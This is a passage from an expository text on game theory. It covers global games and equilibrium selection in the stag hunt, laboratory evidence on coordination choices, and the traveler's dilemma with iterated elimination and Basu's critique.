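The argument also works upward from 0. A hunter with a reading below 0 hunts stag. A hunter with a reading of exactly 0 expects at least 50 from stag and 0 from hare, so the range of readings that lead to stag extends upward, again as far as 50. The only rule that survives is to hunt stag when the reading is below 50 and hare when it is above. Risk dominance switches from stag to hare at the same cutoff.

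The 50-50 belief is justified for the hunter at the cutoff, who is unsure which side of it the other hunter's reading falls on, and it is consistent with the choices that follow from it. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) treat the result as a shortcut that lets an economist predict behaviour from the best response to a 50-50 belief, without supposing that people go through all the rounds of reasoning. They also note that the conclusion follows from Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, because the game has strategic complementarity and only one symmetric equilibrium.

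The size of the errors does not affect the cutoff. If readings were off by at most 0.01 instead of 1, each round would move the limit by less, but it would still stop at 50. With no error, however, both equilibria exist again for every *t* between 0 and 100.

This small error can matter because of what the hunters know about each other. A hunter with a reading of 70 knows that *t* is at most 71, so the other's reading is at most 72. But a hunter with a reading of 72 cannot rule out that the first hunter's reading is 74, and a hunter with a reading of 74 cannot rule out 76. After fifteen such steps the chain reaches 100, where hare is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Both hunters know that *t* is far below 100, but this is not common knowledge, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

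### What the result depends on

The argument needs values of *t* at which one choice is dominant. If *t* could only lie between 10 and 90, no strategy could be eliminated, and always hunting stag and always hunting hare would both remain equilibria. If *t* could exceed 100 but never fall below 0, the elimination would run only downward, leaving hare as the only choice above 50 but both equilibria below it.

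The noise also has to be private, and small compared with the uncertainty the hunters share beforehand. Suppose everyone knows that *t* is usually close to 30. A hunter with a reading of 70 will suspect that the reading is too high and that the other hunter's is lower. If the cutoff is near 70, this hunter will think the other is probably below it, rather than equally likely to be on either side. In the lecture slides *Global Games*, Yildiz works this out for normally distributed errors. If the private readings become exact while the shared uncertainty stays the same, the hunters make the risk-dominant choice. If the private errors and the shared uncertainty shrink together in the right proportion, the cutoff can end up anywhere between 0 and 100, depending on the value the players expected beforehand. If the shared information is more precise still, there can again be several equilibria.

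Van Damme and Carlsson give another case in which a small disturbance does not select hare. In Rousseau's story, a hare that tempts one hunter need not come near the other. Suppose each hunter independently has a 5 percent chance of being tempted by a hare, and otherwise values giving up the hunt at *t*. A hunter who has seen no hare learns nothing about the other, who has a 95 percent chance of keeping to his post. Hunting stag then remains an equilibrium for untempted hunters as long as *t* is no more than 95. In the global game, by contrast, a hunter with a high reading has reason to think the other's reading is high too. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two models has to depend on the situation.

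With more than two hunters, global games and risk dominance no longer give the same answer. If three hunters catch the stag only when all three take part, the global-game cutoff is 33 by van Damme and Carlsson's formulas, while the cutoff under Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance is 38. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner later extended the uniqueness result to games with strategic complementarity and any number of players and actions. A single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on the form of the noise.

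### A laboratory test

Experimenters have tested the two-player prediction with groups of eight people who played for 100 periods. The payoff of the safe choice varied by period and was sometimes low or high enough to make one choice dominant. In one version everyone saw the exact payoff, and in the other each person saw a private, noisy estimate of it. Each player earned the average payoff from playing against everyone else in the group, which leaves the predicted cutoff unchanged.

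On the scale above, where stag pays 100 or 0, the theory predicts that players with private estimates will switch from stag to hare once hare pays 50. Most of them kept hunting stag well beyond that point. Individual switching points ranged from about 47 to 103 with private estimates and from 61 to 101 with exact values. The most common precise rule, which 19 percent of participants followed, was the payoff-dominant one of hunting stag whenever hare paid less than 100. In both versions play moved toward payoff dominance, and the private noise made little difference.

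One possible reason is that the noise gives people little incentive to abandon a high cutoff. In the example with errors of up to 1, suppose the other hunter switches at 95. The best response is to switch at about 93.7, which changes what a hunter does in fewer than one round in 200. Reaching 50 takes many such steps, and people learning from their earnings might never notice the gain from any one.

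The participants' explanations suggest that early choices mattered too. The experimenters concluded that people began with wishful thinking rather than an equilibrium principle. In the groups with the lowest switching points, many members had started with low ones, and the others lowered theirs after failing to coordinate on a higher one. The experimenters were cautious about crediting the results to payoff dominance, and suspected that features of their design had contributed. In an earlier experiment on global games, play was also similar with and without private information, but the researchers saw risk dominance as an important part of the explanation.

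## How often people choose stag

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance fits how people play stag hunts in experiments, which have used enough different payoffs to test both. People who followed payoff dominance would hunt stag in every game, while people who followed risk dominance would hunt it only when its basin of attraction is larger than one half.

### Eight earlier experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight experiments published between 1992 and 2012, which had 970 participants in 90 sessions. They included only treatments in which players could not talk beforehand and did not keep the same partner throughout. These covered 18 sets of payoffs. Hare was risk dominant in 14 of them and stag in two. In the other two, neither was risk dominant because stag's basin of attraction was exactly one half.

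In period 1, between 41 and 91 percent of players chose stag, depending on the payoffs. By period 8, the last period that every experiment included, the range had widened to 0 to 100 percent. Almost everyone chose stag in the two games where it was risk dominant, but where the basin of stag was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

This spread helps to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) gives the average share of stag in the first and last periods of each experiment. In the 1992 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the share fell from 57 to 3 percent when players could not communicate, and the researchers wrote that "coordination failures always occur." In *Playing Safe in Coordination Games* (2003), David Schmidt and colleagues had 160 people each play one of four games for eight periods. The basin of stag was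 one quarter in two of the games and one half in the other two. The share of stag rose from 61 to 66 percent, and Schmidt and colleagues concluded that people choose the payoff-dominant option more often than not.

Paul Straub's *Risk dominance and coordination failures in static games* (1995) reports the widest differences in how often people chose stag. Straub had one group of ten people play each of five games for nine periods. In a game where stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts it with a probability above two thirds, nine of the ten hunted stag in period 8. Stag was not risk dominant in four of the games, and Silva's averages imply that two of these ended with nearly everyone choosing stag and two with nobody choosing it. With only one group per game, Straub could not separate the effect of the payoffs from chance differences between groups. People in a session respond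 to one another, so one or two early choices can move a whole group towards stag or hare.

The size of the basin accounts for part of the variation. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a player's chance of choosing stag in period 8 rose strongly with the size of the basin. Once they controlled for basin size, whether stag was risk dominant made no further difference. Their data were not ideal for measuring the effect, because 72 percent of the payoff sets had a basin between one fifth and one third.

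### Sixteen games at once

They therefore ran an experiment with a wider range of basins. In each of 15 periods, seventy Brown University undergraduates saw sixteen stag hunts on one screen and made a choice in every one. The computer paired them with someone new for each period. At the end it drew one game from one period at random and paid them for it, at 35 dollars per 100 points.

These were the games with equilibrium payoffs of 90 and 60 points, in which *b* was 25, 45, 65 or 85 and *d* was 10, 20, 30 or 40. To compare these games with earlier ones, which used other units, Dal Bó and colleagues divided each loss from deviating by the gap between the two equilibrium payoffs:

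- Λ = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*) is the loss from leaving the stag equilibrium alone.
- λ = (*c* − *d*) / (*a* − *c*) is the loss from leaving the hare equilibrium alone.

The basin of stag is then Λ / (Λ + λ). With *b* = 45 and *d* = 30, for example, Λ = 45/30 = 1.5 and λ = 30/30 = 1, so the basin is 0.6.

Each cell below gives the basin of stag, followed by the percentage of players who chose stag in period 1 and in period 15.

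| | *d* = 40 | *d* = 30 | *d* = 20 | *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***b* = 25** | 0.76: 84, 97 | 0.68: 81, 96 | 0.62: 73, 91 | 0.57: 63, 57 |
| ***b* = 45** | 0.69: 84, 96 | 0.60: 74, 80 | 0.53: 59, 40 | 0.47: 43, 19 |
| ***b* = 65** | 0.56: 73, 84 | 0.45: 56, 36 | 0.38: 47, 20 | 0.33: 44, 10 |
| ***b* = 85** | 0.20: 60, 50 | 0.14: 51, 21 | 0.11: 39, 11 | 0.09: 40, 9 |

Over all sixteen games, the share of stag fell from 61 percent in period 1 to 51 percent in period 15. The share rose in six games, all with a basin above 0.55, and fell in the other ten. A majority chose stag in eleven games in period 1 but in only seven in period 15.

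Stag was risk dominant in eight of the games, but in one of these (*b* = 45, *d* = 20) only 40 percent of players were choosing it by the end. More players, 50 percent, chose it in a game with a basin of only 0.2 (*b* = 85, *d* = 40). A player who hunts stag alone in that game loses just 20 points, the smallest such loss in the experiment, and some players may have thought it worth the risk.

Results also varied between sessions of the same game. When *b* was 25 and *d* was 10, stag was risk dominant and 57 percent of players chose it in period 15. In one session the share climbed above 90 percent, and in another it dropped below 20 percent.

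The share of stag choices rose steeply with the size of stag's basin where stag was risk dominant, but only slightly where hare was. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to Silva, the version of the study that Dal Bó and colleagues published in 2021 also reports that most people's choices fit a simple rule, such as hunting stag whenever its basin is above a cutoff.

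### One game at a time

Seeing sixteen games on the screen might affect how people play. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues had 134 other students play just one game for 15 periods, either the one with *b* = 45 and *d* = 30 or the one with *b* = 65 and *d* = 20. In both, students chose stag more often than others had when the same game was one of sixteen. The difference was significant from the third period on in the first game, which has a basin of 0.6, and from the start in the second, which has a basin of 0.38. In the second game, where hare is risk dominant, the share of stag rose to a high level with experience, whereas it had fallen to 20 percent when the game was one of sixteen. The eight earlier experiments, which also gave people one game at a time, had similar results.

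One possible reason is that sixteen games are harder to think through. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues kept to one game per session but complicated it by adding three options between hare and stag. Two players who chose the same option earned 60, 68, 75, 83 or 90 points each, so there were five equilibria instead of two. Few people picked the added options, and the ratio of stag to hare choices was about the same as in the simple version, so this kind of complexity did not make people more cautious.

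They found better evidence that people carry their reasoning over from one game to another. In period 1, players were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games beside it on the screen had large basins. The chance of stag rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the average basin of the adjacent games. The estimate for period 15 was no smaller, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. This shows that neighbouring games matter, but it doesn't explain why presenting sixteen games together should lower the share of stag in games with a medium-sized basin.

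### Attitudes to risk

Risk aversion shrinks stag's basin of attraction, so if many participants were risk averse, that could explain why some avoided stag even where it was risk dominant.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by paying another 70 students in lottery tickets. A student who earned 90 points in the game drawn for payment had a 90 percent chance of winning 35 dollars, and one who earned 60 points had a 60 percent chance. Because the only possible prizes were 35 dollars and nothing, even a very cautious player should want the highest average number of points, which gives the best chance of winning. If risk aversion had been keeping people from choosing stag, the lottery should have made stag more common.

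Paying in lottery tickets made almost no difference to how often people chose stag. The share of stag choices differed significantly between the two payment schemes in three of the sixteen games in period 1, and in none by period 15. Three of the eight earlier experiments had also paid in lottery tickets, and their participants did not choose stag consistently more or less often than those in the other five. But lottery payment is meant to make people risk neutral, and Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos reported in 2021 that it failed to do so in two standard tests of risk attitude. If it also failed here, the similar results don't rule out an effect of risk aversion.

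In a pilot study, *Behavioral Determinants of Play in a Stag-Hunt Coordination Game* (Kos, 2012), none of several common measures of attitude to risk explained people's first choices in a repeated stag hunt. In another experiment, participants chose between lotteries, as a measure of their attitude to risk, and stated how likely they thought the other player was to make each choice. Their attitude to risk did not explain how they played, but most of their choices were consistent with a best response to their stated beliefs.

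In *How Sensitive is Strategy Selection in Coordination Games?*, Berninghaus, Todorova and Vogt found that participants who were asked to rate their own willingness to take risks before playing a coordination game chose the risk-dominant option more often than those who were not asked.

### When the better equilibrium is much better

The belief threshold does not depend on how much better the stag equilibrium is than the hare equilibrium. An experiment published in 2022 varied that difference between two games while keeping the gaps *a* − *b* and *c* − *d* at 11 and 13 points, which kept the threshold at about 0.54. In the first game, players earned 62 points each if both hunted stag and 61 each if both hunted hare. In the second, each player earned 71 points more when both hunted stag than when both hunted hare.

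Groups of 16 played one of the games for 75 periods with changing partners. In the game with the one-point difference, 64 percent chose stag in the first period and 50 percent in the last. In the other game, the share rose from 81 to 88 percent. The final 50 percent was an average over four groups. One had settled on stag, one almost entirely on hare, and two were split about evenly. With only four groups per game, the difference between the games was statistically significant in fewer than half of the periods, and then only at the 10 percent level.

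A second experiment asked 60 people to choose in 40 stag hunts without telling them the outcomes. The games came in ten sets of four. Within a set, the experimenter raised *a* and *b* by the same amount and lowered *c* and *d* by that amount, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Choices still differed significantly among the four games in five of the ten sets. In all five, stag was worthwhile only for a player at least 63 percent sure that the other would choose stag.

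These changes could still affect a player's belief about what the other hunter will do, if people expect a large joint gain to attract others. A 2024 experiment that recorded both beliefs and choices supports this explanation. Differences in belief accounted for most of people's reaction to payoff dominance, as well as for their reaction to risk dominance.

Silva proposes a measure that combines the two considerations. It starts by expressing payoffs as fractions of *a* − *d*, the gap between hunting stag together and hunting it alone:

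- *u* = (*c* − *d*) / (*a* − *d*), which is what a player loses by leaving the hare equilibrium alone,
- *v* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *d*), which is what a player loses by leaving the stag equilibrium alone.

The pull of stag's payoff is *e* / (*e* + *e*^*u*), where *e* is about 2.718. It is larger when the stag equilibrium has a much higher payoff than the hare equilibrium. The pull of hare's safety is *e*^*u* / (*e*^*u* + *e*^*v*), which is larger when a player loses more by leaving hare than by leaving stag. Dividing the first by the second gives what Silva calls relative salience. This ratio is 0.97 for the game with the one-point difference and 1.38 for the game with the 71-point difference, which is consistent with what people chose.

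Silva then tested the measure on ten experiments, covering 33 games and about 2,500 people, in which stag was never risk dominant. In 77 percent of sessions, at least half of the players chose stag in the first period, but by the last period at least half were choosing hare in 71 percent of sessions. Relative salience predicted final choices, while the size of hare's basin added nothing significant. Relative salience had to be above about 1.15 on average for more than half of the players to keep choosing stag, and between 0.95 and 1.05 it did not help predict choices. Silva developed and evaluated the formula on the same experiments, and it has not yet been shown to work on new games.

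### Payoffs above and below zero

Subtracting the same amount from all four payoffs also leaves the belief threshold unchanged. If a hunter with a 60 percent chance of meeting a stag hunter should hunt stag when all the payoffs are gains, the hunter should still do so when the subtraction turns some of them into losses, but people do not always behave that way.

In *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Rydval and Ortmann gave students in Prague five stag hunts on a sheet of paper and five minutes to choose, with no feedback. The payoffs were in Czech koruna, about 30 to the dollar.

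| *a* | *b* and *c* | *d* | Belief threshold | Chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.29 | 79.6% |
| 80 | 50 | 10 | 0.57 | 48.0% |
| 20 | −10 | −50 | 0.57 | 58.2% |
| 240 | 150 | 30 | 0.57 | 47.5% |
| 60 | −30 | −150 | 0.57 | 47.5% |

In the third row, the payoffs are those of the second row minus 60. Hunting hare now guarantees a small loss, and players gain only if both hunt stag. The share of students who chose stag was ten percentage points higher than in the second row. About 70 percent made the same choice in both games, and among the rest, switches from hare to stag were twice as common as switches the other way. But when all payoffs were three times as large, making hare a certain loss had no effect.

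Two different reactions to losses could be at work. Someone who is loss averse feels a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so each extra dollar lost counts for more than a dollar gained. Someone who is loss avoiding dislikes any loss at all, as if paying a fixed fine *f* on top of it, however small it is. If hare is a certain loss and stag pays off only when both hunt it, the fine applies to *b*, *c* and *d* but not to *a*. The belief threshold then falls to

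(*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*) + *f*).

With a fine of 10 koruna, the threshold in the third row drops from 0.57 to 0.50. In the last row it drops only to 0.55, because the same fine is small relative to the larger payoffs. Rydval and Ortmann instead attribute the lack of an effect there to loss aversion. They think the possible loss of 150 koruna scares people away from stag, but their data fit either explanation.

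Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, designed their games to tell the two apart. They shifted the payoffs of a stag hunt up or down and sorted the resulting games into five categories by which payoffs fell below zero. In category 1, all four payoffs are gains. In category 2, only *d* is a loss, so hunting stag is the only choice that can lose money. In category 3, *c* and *d* are losses. In category 4, only *a* is a gain, so hunting hare always loses money. In category 5, all four payoffs are losses.

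Loss avoidance should make stag most common in category 4 and least common in category 2. In the other three categories, a fixed fine applies equally to both choices and so cancels out. Loss aversion should make stag least common in category 3, where hunting stag alone means a bigger loss but hunting it together only means a bigger gain. In categories 1 and 5, the two gaps are both in gains or both in losses, so loss aversion does not favor either choice.

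Two groups of 603 British adults, recruited online, each made a single choice in one category. The percentages who chose stag were as follows.

| Category | Payoffs below zero | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *d* | 77 | 74 |
| 1 and 5 together | none, or all | 82 | 78 |
| 3 | *c* and *d* | 92 | 90 |
| 4 | *b*, *c* and *d* | 99 | 87 |

In both experiments, stag was significantly more common in category 4 than in category 2, as loss avoidance predicts. Stag was more common in category 3 than in categories 1 and 5, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. The gap between categories 4 and 2 shrank from 22 to 13 points in the replication. Participants in the replication had first made a choice in Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when neither player cooperates, and this may have influenced their later choices. All the choices were hypothetical. Kuper-Smith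 and Korn think it unlikely that real payments would shrink or reverse the effect, but they found much weaker loss avoidance in their paid experiments, which used repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

Loss avoidance may affect choices more over many rounds. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2010), in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, had people play three versions of a stag hunt that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. They tested whether people avoid a choice that is sure to lose, and whether they avoid one that might lose when the alternative is a sure gain. Differences between the versions were hard to detect in the first round and grew as play went on. The significant differences were in the direction that loss avoidance predicts.

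### Partners, stakes and participants

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for modest sums. In the experiment with sixteen games, the difference between the two equilibria was worth 10.50 dollars in the one game that counted. When Rydval and Ortmann tripled the payoffs, the share of stag choices stayed the same in the games with only gains, but fell from 58.2 to 47.5 percent in those where choosing hare guaranteed a loss. Even then, the largest prize was only about 8 dollars, and they paid only around 15 percent of the pairs. They also could not make anyone pay a loss. Two participants owed 50 koruna, and one of them never came to pay. The adults in Kuper-Smith and Korn's experiments were about 40 years old on average and chose stag more often than most students did, but they chose only once and for no money, so age may not be the reason.

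Results also depend on how often the same people meet. The earlier experiments disagreed most about games with a basin of 0.2, and Dal Bó and colleagues noticed that stag was more common in those where pairs could expect to meet more often. Battalio and colleagues drew partners at random from groups of eight for 75 periods, so any two people met about eleven times. Straub never matched the same pair twice, and neither did Schmidt and colleagues. A player who may meet a partner again has some reason to hunt stag now in the hope that the partner will do so later, and the belief threshold for a single round doesn't account for this. None of the pooled data come from people who kept one partner throughout.

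## How undercutting leads to the lowest claim

A hunter can justify either stag or hare, depending on what he expects the other to do. Lucy can likewise justify almost any claim if she doesn't ask whether Pete could justify the claim she expects from him. If she asks this at every level of his reasoning and hers, the only claim she can justify is 2.

### Crossing out claims one at a time

The elimination starts at the top. This table gives Lucy's payoff from the three highest claims when the penalty *R* is 2.

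| Pete's claim | Lucy claims 98 | Lucy claims 99 | Lucy claims 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any *m* below 98 | *m* − 2 | *m* − 2 | *m* − 2 |
| 98 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| 99 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 |

A claim of 99 weakly dominates a claim of 100, meaning that it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Lucy gains 2 dollars by writing 99 instead of 100 if Pete writes 99, and 1 dollar if he writes 100. If Pete writes any lower number, both claims pay her the same amount.

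*Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) presents the whole argument as repeated removal of weakly dominated claims, but weak dominance is a doubtful reason for ruling out a choice. If Lucy is certain that Pete will claim 50, she gets 48 from either 99 or 100, so she has no reason to prefer 99 to 100. In some games, removing weakly dominated choices also discards equilibria. Removing strictly dominated choices, which always pay less than some alternative, never discards a pure equilibrium, as the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains.

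A better argument against claiming 100 is that no belief about Pete makes it Lucy's best response. Let *m* be the highest claim she thinks he might make. If *m* is 99 or 100, claiming 99 pays her more on average than claiming 100. If *m* is 98 or less, claiming *m* is better than claiming 100, because she gets the same from either when Pete claims less than *m* and avoids the penalty when he claims exactly *m*.

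In a two-player game with finitely many choices, if a choice is not a best response to any belief, some random mixture of the other choices strictly dominates it. No single claim strictly dominates 100. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, suggest claiming 99 nearly always and 2 otherwise. But this mixture pays less than 100 does if Pete claims 98, because 99 then pays 96, the same as 100, and 2 pays only 4.

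To beat claiming 100 whatever Pete does, a mixture has to cover the whole range. Suppose Lucy claims 99 about 90 percent of the time, 98 about 9 percent, 97 about 0.9 percent and so on down to 2, with each claim a tenth as likely as the one above it. If Pete claims 100, she averages 100.89, compared with 100 from claiming 100 herself. If he claims 98, she averages 96.21 instead of 96. Against low claims the advantage is tiny but always positive, because the mixture has some chance of matching Pete's claim or falling just below it. Claims so far below his that she would earn less than by claiming 100 are rarer still.

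The first round removes only 100, because every claim *n* from 2 to 99 is the best response for a player who is sure that the other will claim *n* + 1. The second round removes 99, now the highest claim, by the same argument. While Pete might claim 100, 98 does not weakly dominate 99, but it does once 100 is removed. The claims from 2 to 98 survive this round, since each is still the best response to the claim above it.

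Each round therefore removes one claim, and 98 rounds remove every claim from 100 down to 3. A choice is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of choices that are not a best response to any belief. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 2 is rationalizable.

This result is stronger than the uniqueness of the equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that Nash equilibrium identifies stable outcomes without specifying how players reach them. The elimination argument shows how players can reach the equilibrium, because it starts from no assumption about what the other player will claim.

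### Any penalty above 1

Let *H* be the highest claim left in some round. Compared with *H*, a claim of *H* − 1 pays

- *R* more if the other player claims *H* − 1,
- *R* − 1 more if the other player claims *H*,
- the same if the other player claims anything lower.

Both gains are positive whenever *R* is above 1. The best response to any claim above 2 is still to claim one dollar less, so the elimination again takes 98 rounds. Even with a penalty of 1.01 dollars, when Lucy gains only one cent by undercutting a matching claim, the elimination still continues from 100 to 2.

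With a penalty of exactly 1, undercutting a matching claim gains nothing. Every pair of matching claims is then an equilibrium, and every claim is rationalizable. Raising the penalty by one cent barely changes the payoffs, but it changes the theory's prediction from any claim to the lowest one.

The cutoff for the penalty is 1 dollar because claims are in whole dollars. If the travelers could include cents in their claims, any penalty above one cent would lead to the minimum. The range of claims affects only the number of rounds of undercutting. Osborne and Rubinstein use claims from 180 to 300 dollars and a penalty of 5 dollars. Undercutting a matching claim by 1 dollar gains 4 dollars, and 120 rounds lower the claims from 300 to 180 dollars.

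### What the travelers have to know about each other

*On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the argument: the players maximize their payoffs, they care only about their own money, and their rationality is common knowledge.

Each further round relies on more of the third assumption. Lucy can rule out 100 just by being rational. To rule out 99, she has to know that Pete is rational and so won't write 100. To rule out 98, she has to know that Pete knows that she is rational. The last round, which removes 3, requires a chain of 97 such steps. *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009) gives the general result that a choice is rationalizable exactly when a player could make it in a situation where rationality is common knowledge. Part of this result goes back to Tan and Werlang in 1988.

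High claims remain reasonable if the chain of reasoning stops early. Suppose both travelers are rational and know this about each other, but know nothing further. Lucy can then claim 98 because she expects Pete to claim 99. She can expect this because, for all she knows, he thinks she might claim 100. Even ten rounds of elimination leave every claim up to 90.

A mediator does not change the result if the travelers can ignore the advice. The mediator might draw a pair of claims at random, by a method both travelers know, and privately tell each traveler which claim to make. If each does best to follow the advice after hearing it, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis report that the only correlated equilibrium in the traveler's dilemma is for both to claim 2.

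The travelers can do much better if they have to decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the advice. In one of Leonardos and Melolidakis's examples, the mediator in effect tosses a coin and tells both to claim 100 or both to claim 98, so each earns 99 on average. A traveler who opts out and always claims 99 earns 101 or 96, an average of 98.5, and no other fixed claim averages more than 99. Neither traveler gains by opting out because they don't know which claim they would have to undercut. If the mediator always said 100, either could opt out and earn 101 by claiming 99.

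### Basu's objection

Basu does not dispute any step of the elimination. In Scientific American, he suggests that altruism, social habits and faulty reasoning explain most people's high claims. Even without these influences, he thinks, two clever players who want only to make as much money as possible would still claim something in the 90s. If he is right, the argument leaves out something about rational play.

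He also shows why this intuition is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose each ruthless player expects the other to choose from 90 to 99. Then 98 is at least as good as 99 against every claim in that range, and better against 98 and 99, so neither player should write 99. Both can work this out, which leaves 90 to 98. The same reasoning then removes 98 and, one by one, all the remaining claims in the range.

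No other definition of "large numbers" would work either. For rational players to agree on a set of claims, each claim in it must be a best response to some belief about which claim in the set the other player will make. Because claims are whole numbers up to 100, the set has a highest claim. If that claim is above 2, then for any such belief some lower claim has a higher expected payoff, so the highest claim can't be a best response. The set therefore can't contain any large claims.

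Basu puts the blame on common knowledge of rationality. In the Scientific American sidebar *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he compares it to the universal set, which contains everything. Early set theorists assumed this set existed until they traced several paradoxes to it. He expects common knowledge of rationality to turn out to be a source of paradoxes too.

Kaushik Basu says he would "forget game-theoretic logic", write something like 95 and expect the other player to do likewise. He sees a kind of "meta-rationality" in this, since two players who both reject the argument for undercutting do well. If both write 95, each passes up only one dollar, because 94 would have paid 96.

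### Replies to Basu

Adam Brandenburger, a game theorist at New York University, replied in a letter in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*. He agreed that games like this one are a serious problem for Nash equilibrium, but not for game theory as a whole. The conditions that lead players to an equilibrium are very strict, and rationality alone is far from enough. In the traveler's dilemma, it rules out only a claim of 100. This accounts for most real players, who have little reason to credit each other with 97 levels of knowledge, but not for Basu's two ruthless players, who both know the whole argument and know that the other does too.

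Moro and colleagues make a similar complaint about three later explanations of high claims, all of which assume that each player is less sure the other is rational. They find these explanations reasonable for ordinary players. But most of the game theorists who played one another in an experiment also avoided claiming 2, and Moro and colleagues think these experts had good reason to believe their opponents understood the undercutting argument.

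Moro and colleagues propose a second test for bad choices. They call a choice "derivatively dominated" if, whatever the other player does, it leads to an outcome that is strongly Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other outcome pays both players more. A claim of 2 is derivatively dominated because it always gives its owner 2 or 4 dollars and the other player 2 or nothing, and both would get 100 if both claimed 100. Betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma is not derivatively dominated, because a lone betrayer gets the highest payoff in the game, so no other outcome pays both players more.

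Moro and colleagues find that all claims from 2 to 97 fail their test. By their definition, 98 fails too. At best, it pays 100 to its owner and 96 to the other traveler, and both get more if they claim 99 and 100, which pay 101 and 97. The usual elimination rules out 3 to 100, so the two tests together leave no claim. Moro and colleagues conclude that the game has no rational choice for players who want a payoff "as high as possible".

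Moro and colleagues then suggest that the players aim for a high payoff rather than the highest. They draw on Basu's 1994 paper, in which the players think only in terms of "high" and "low" claims. If both claim high, both payoffs are high, and otherwise both are low, so a high claim is never worse than a low one and sometimes better. As Basu noted, this works only while "high" stays vague, because a precise boundary would start the undercutting again. It also requires a small penalty. With a penalty of 80, claims of 90 and 95 are both high, but the payoffs are 170 and 10. When the penalty is large, Moro and colleagues fall back on the goal of earning something for certain, which only the lowest claim secures.

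The weak point of this proposal is that its test rejects 98 even for a player who is sure that the other will write 99, although 98 then pays 100, more than any other claim. Moro and colleagues acknowledge that they are redefining rationality. They justify the test by saying that even selfish players could implicitly agree to avoid outcomes that are worse for both. But each traveler, unlike the players in a stag hunt, would gain by breaking such an agreement.

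Daniels (2021), in *A Problem with the Traveller's Dilemma*, argues that the game's unusual structure defeats the argument for claiming 2, so even idealized players can avoid that outcome. Tin Perkov has tried to make Basu's vague categories rigorous. According to a review by Riccardo Bruni, Perkov groups the claims into ranges such as high, middle and low, defines preferences over the ranges, and finds that the stability of high claims depends on the penalty. He also criticizes Daniels's theory. Grouping the claims changes the game, because players who compare ranges ignore the one-dollar differences that the elimination depends on.

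### Prisoner's dilemmas up close, stag hunts at a distance

The effect of comparing fewer claims is easiest to see with only two. Suppose the travelers may write only *n* or a claim *s* dollars higher, *n* + *s*. In the notation of the stag hunt, with the higher claim as stag, the payoffs are

- *a* = *n* + *s* when both claim high,
- *b* = *n* + *R* for claiming low against a high claim,
- *c* = *n* when both claim low,
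- *d* = *n* − *R* for claiming high against a low claim.

If *s* is below *R*, then *b* exceeds *a* and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *s* is above *R*, then *a* exceeds *b* and the game is a stag hunt. Ramírez and colleagues also count the case where *s* equals *R* as a coordination game, but there undercutting a high claim gives the same payoff as matching it, and the low claim weakly dominates the high one.

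The gain from joining a player who claims high is *a* − *b* = *s* − *R*, and the loss from claiming high alone is *c* − *d* = *R*. The belief threshold is therefore

*R* / ((*s* − *R*) + *R*) = *R* / *s*.

The threshold depends on the distance between the claims, not on their level. The high claim is risk dominant when the distance *s* is more than twice the penalty *R*. The table gives the threshold for several distances and penalties.

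| Distance *s* | *R* = 2 | *R* = 10 | *R* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.67 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 0.20 | tie | prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 | tie |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The bottom row shows the game in which the travelers can claim only 2 or 100. In this game, claiming 100 is risk dominant by a wide margin when the penalty is 2, but claiming 2 is narrowly risk dominant when the penalty is 50.

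The full game contains 4,851 pairs of different claims. When the penalty is 2, only 98 of these pairs are prisoner's dilemmas, 97 are ties, and the other 4,656, or 96 percent, are stag hunts. When the penalty is 50, three quarters are prisoner's dilemmas, but the equilibrium is the same.

A few pairs of claims that form prisoner's dilemmas are enough to destroy the high equilibrium, because a single profitable alternative claim breaks an equilibrium. Two matching claims of *n* form an equilibrium as long as no permitted claim is below *n* by less than the penalty *R*. Suppose *R* is 2 and the manager accepts only multiples of ten. A traveler who undercuts a claim of 100 must drop to 90 or lower and gets at most 92, so (100, 100) is an equilibrium, as is every other matching pair. If the manager also accepts 99, a traveler can undercut 100 and get 101, so (100, 100) is no longer an equilibrium.

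In the full game, every claim except the lowest has another claim one dollar below it. Ramírez and colleagues call the resulting descent the "stairway to hell". Basu sees the same pattern in arms races and in price wars between two firms, where each small step benefits the side that takes it but the sequence leaves both worse off. If the manager refused only the claim of 99, neither traveler could undercut 100 by one dollar, and (100, 100) would again be an equilibrium, though not a strict one.

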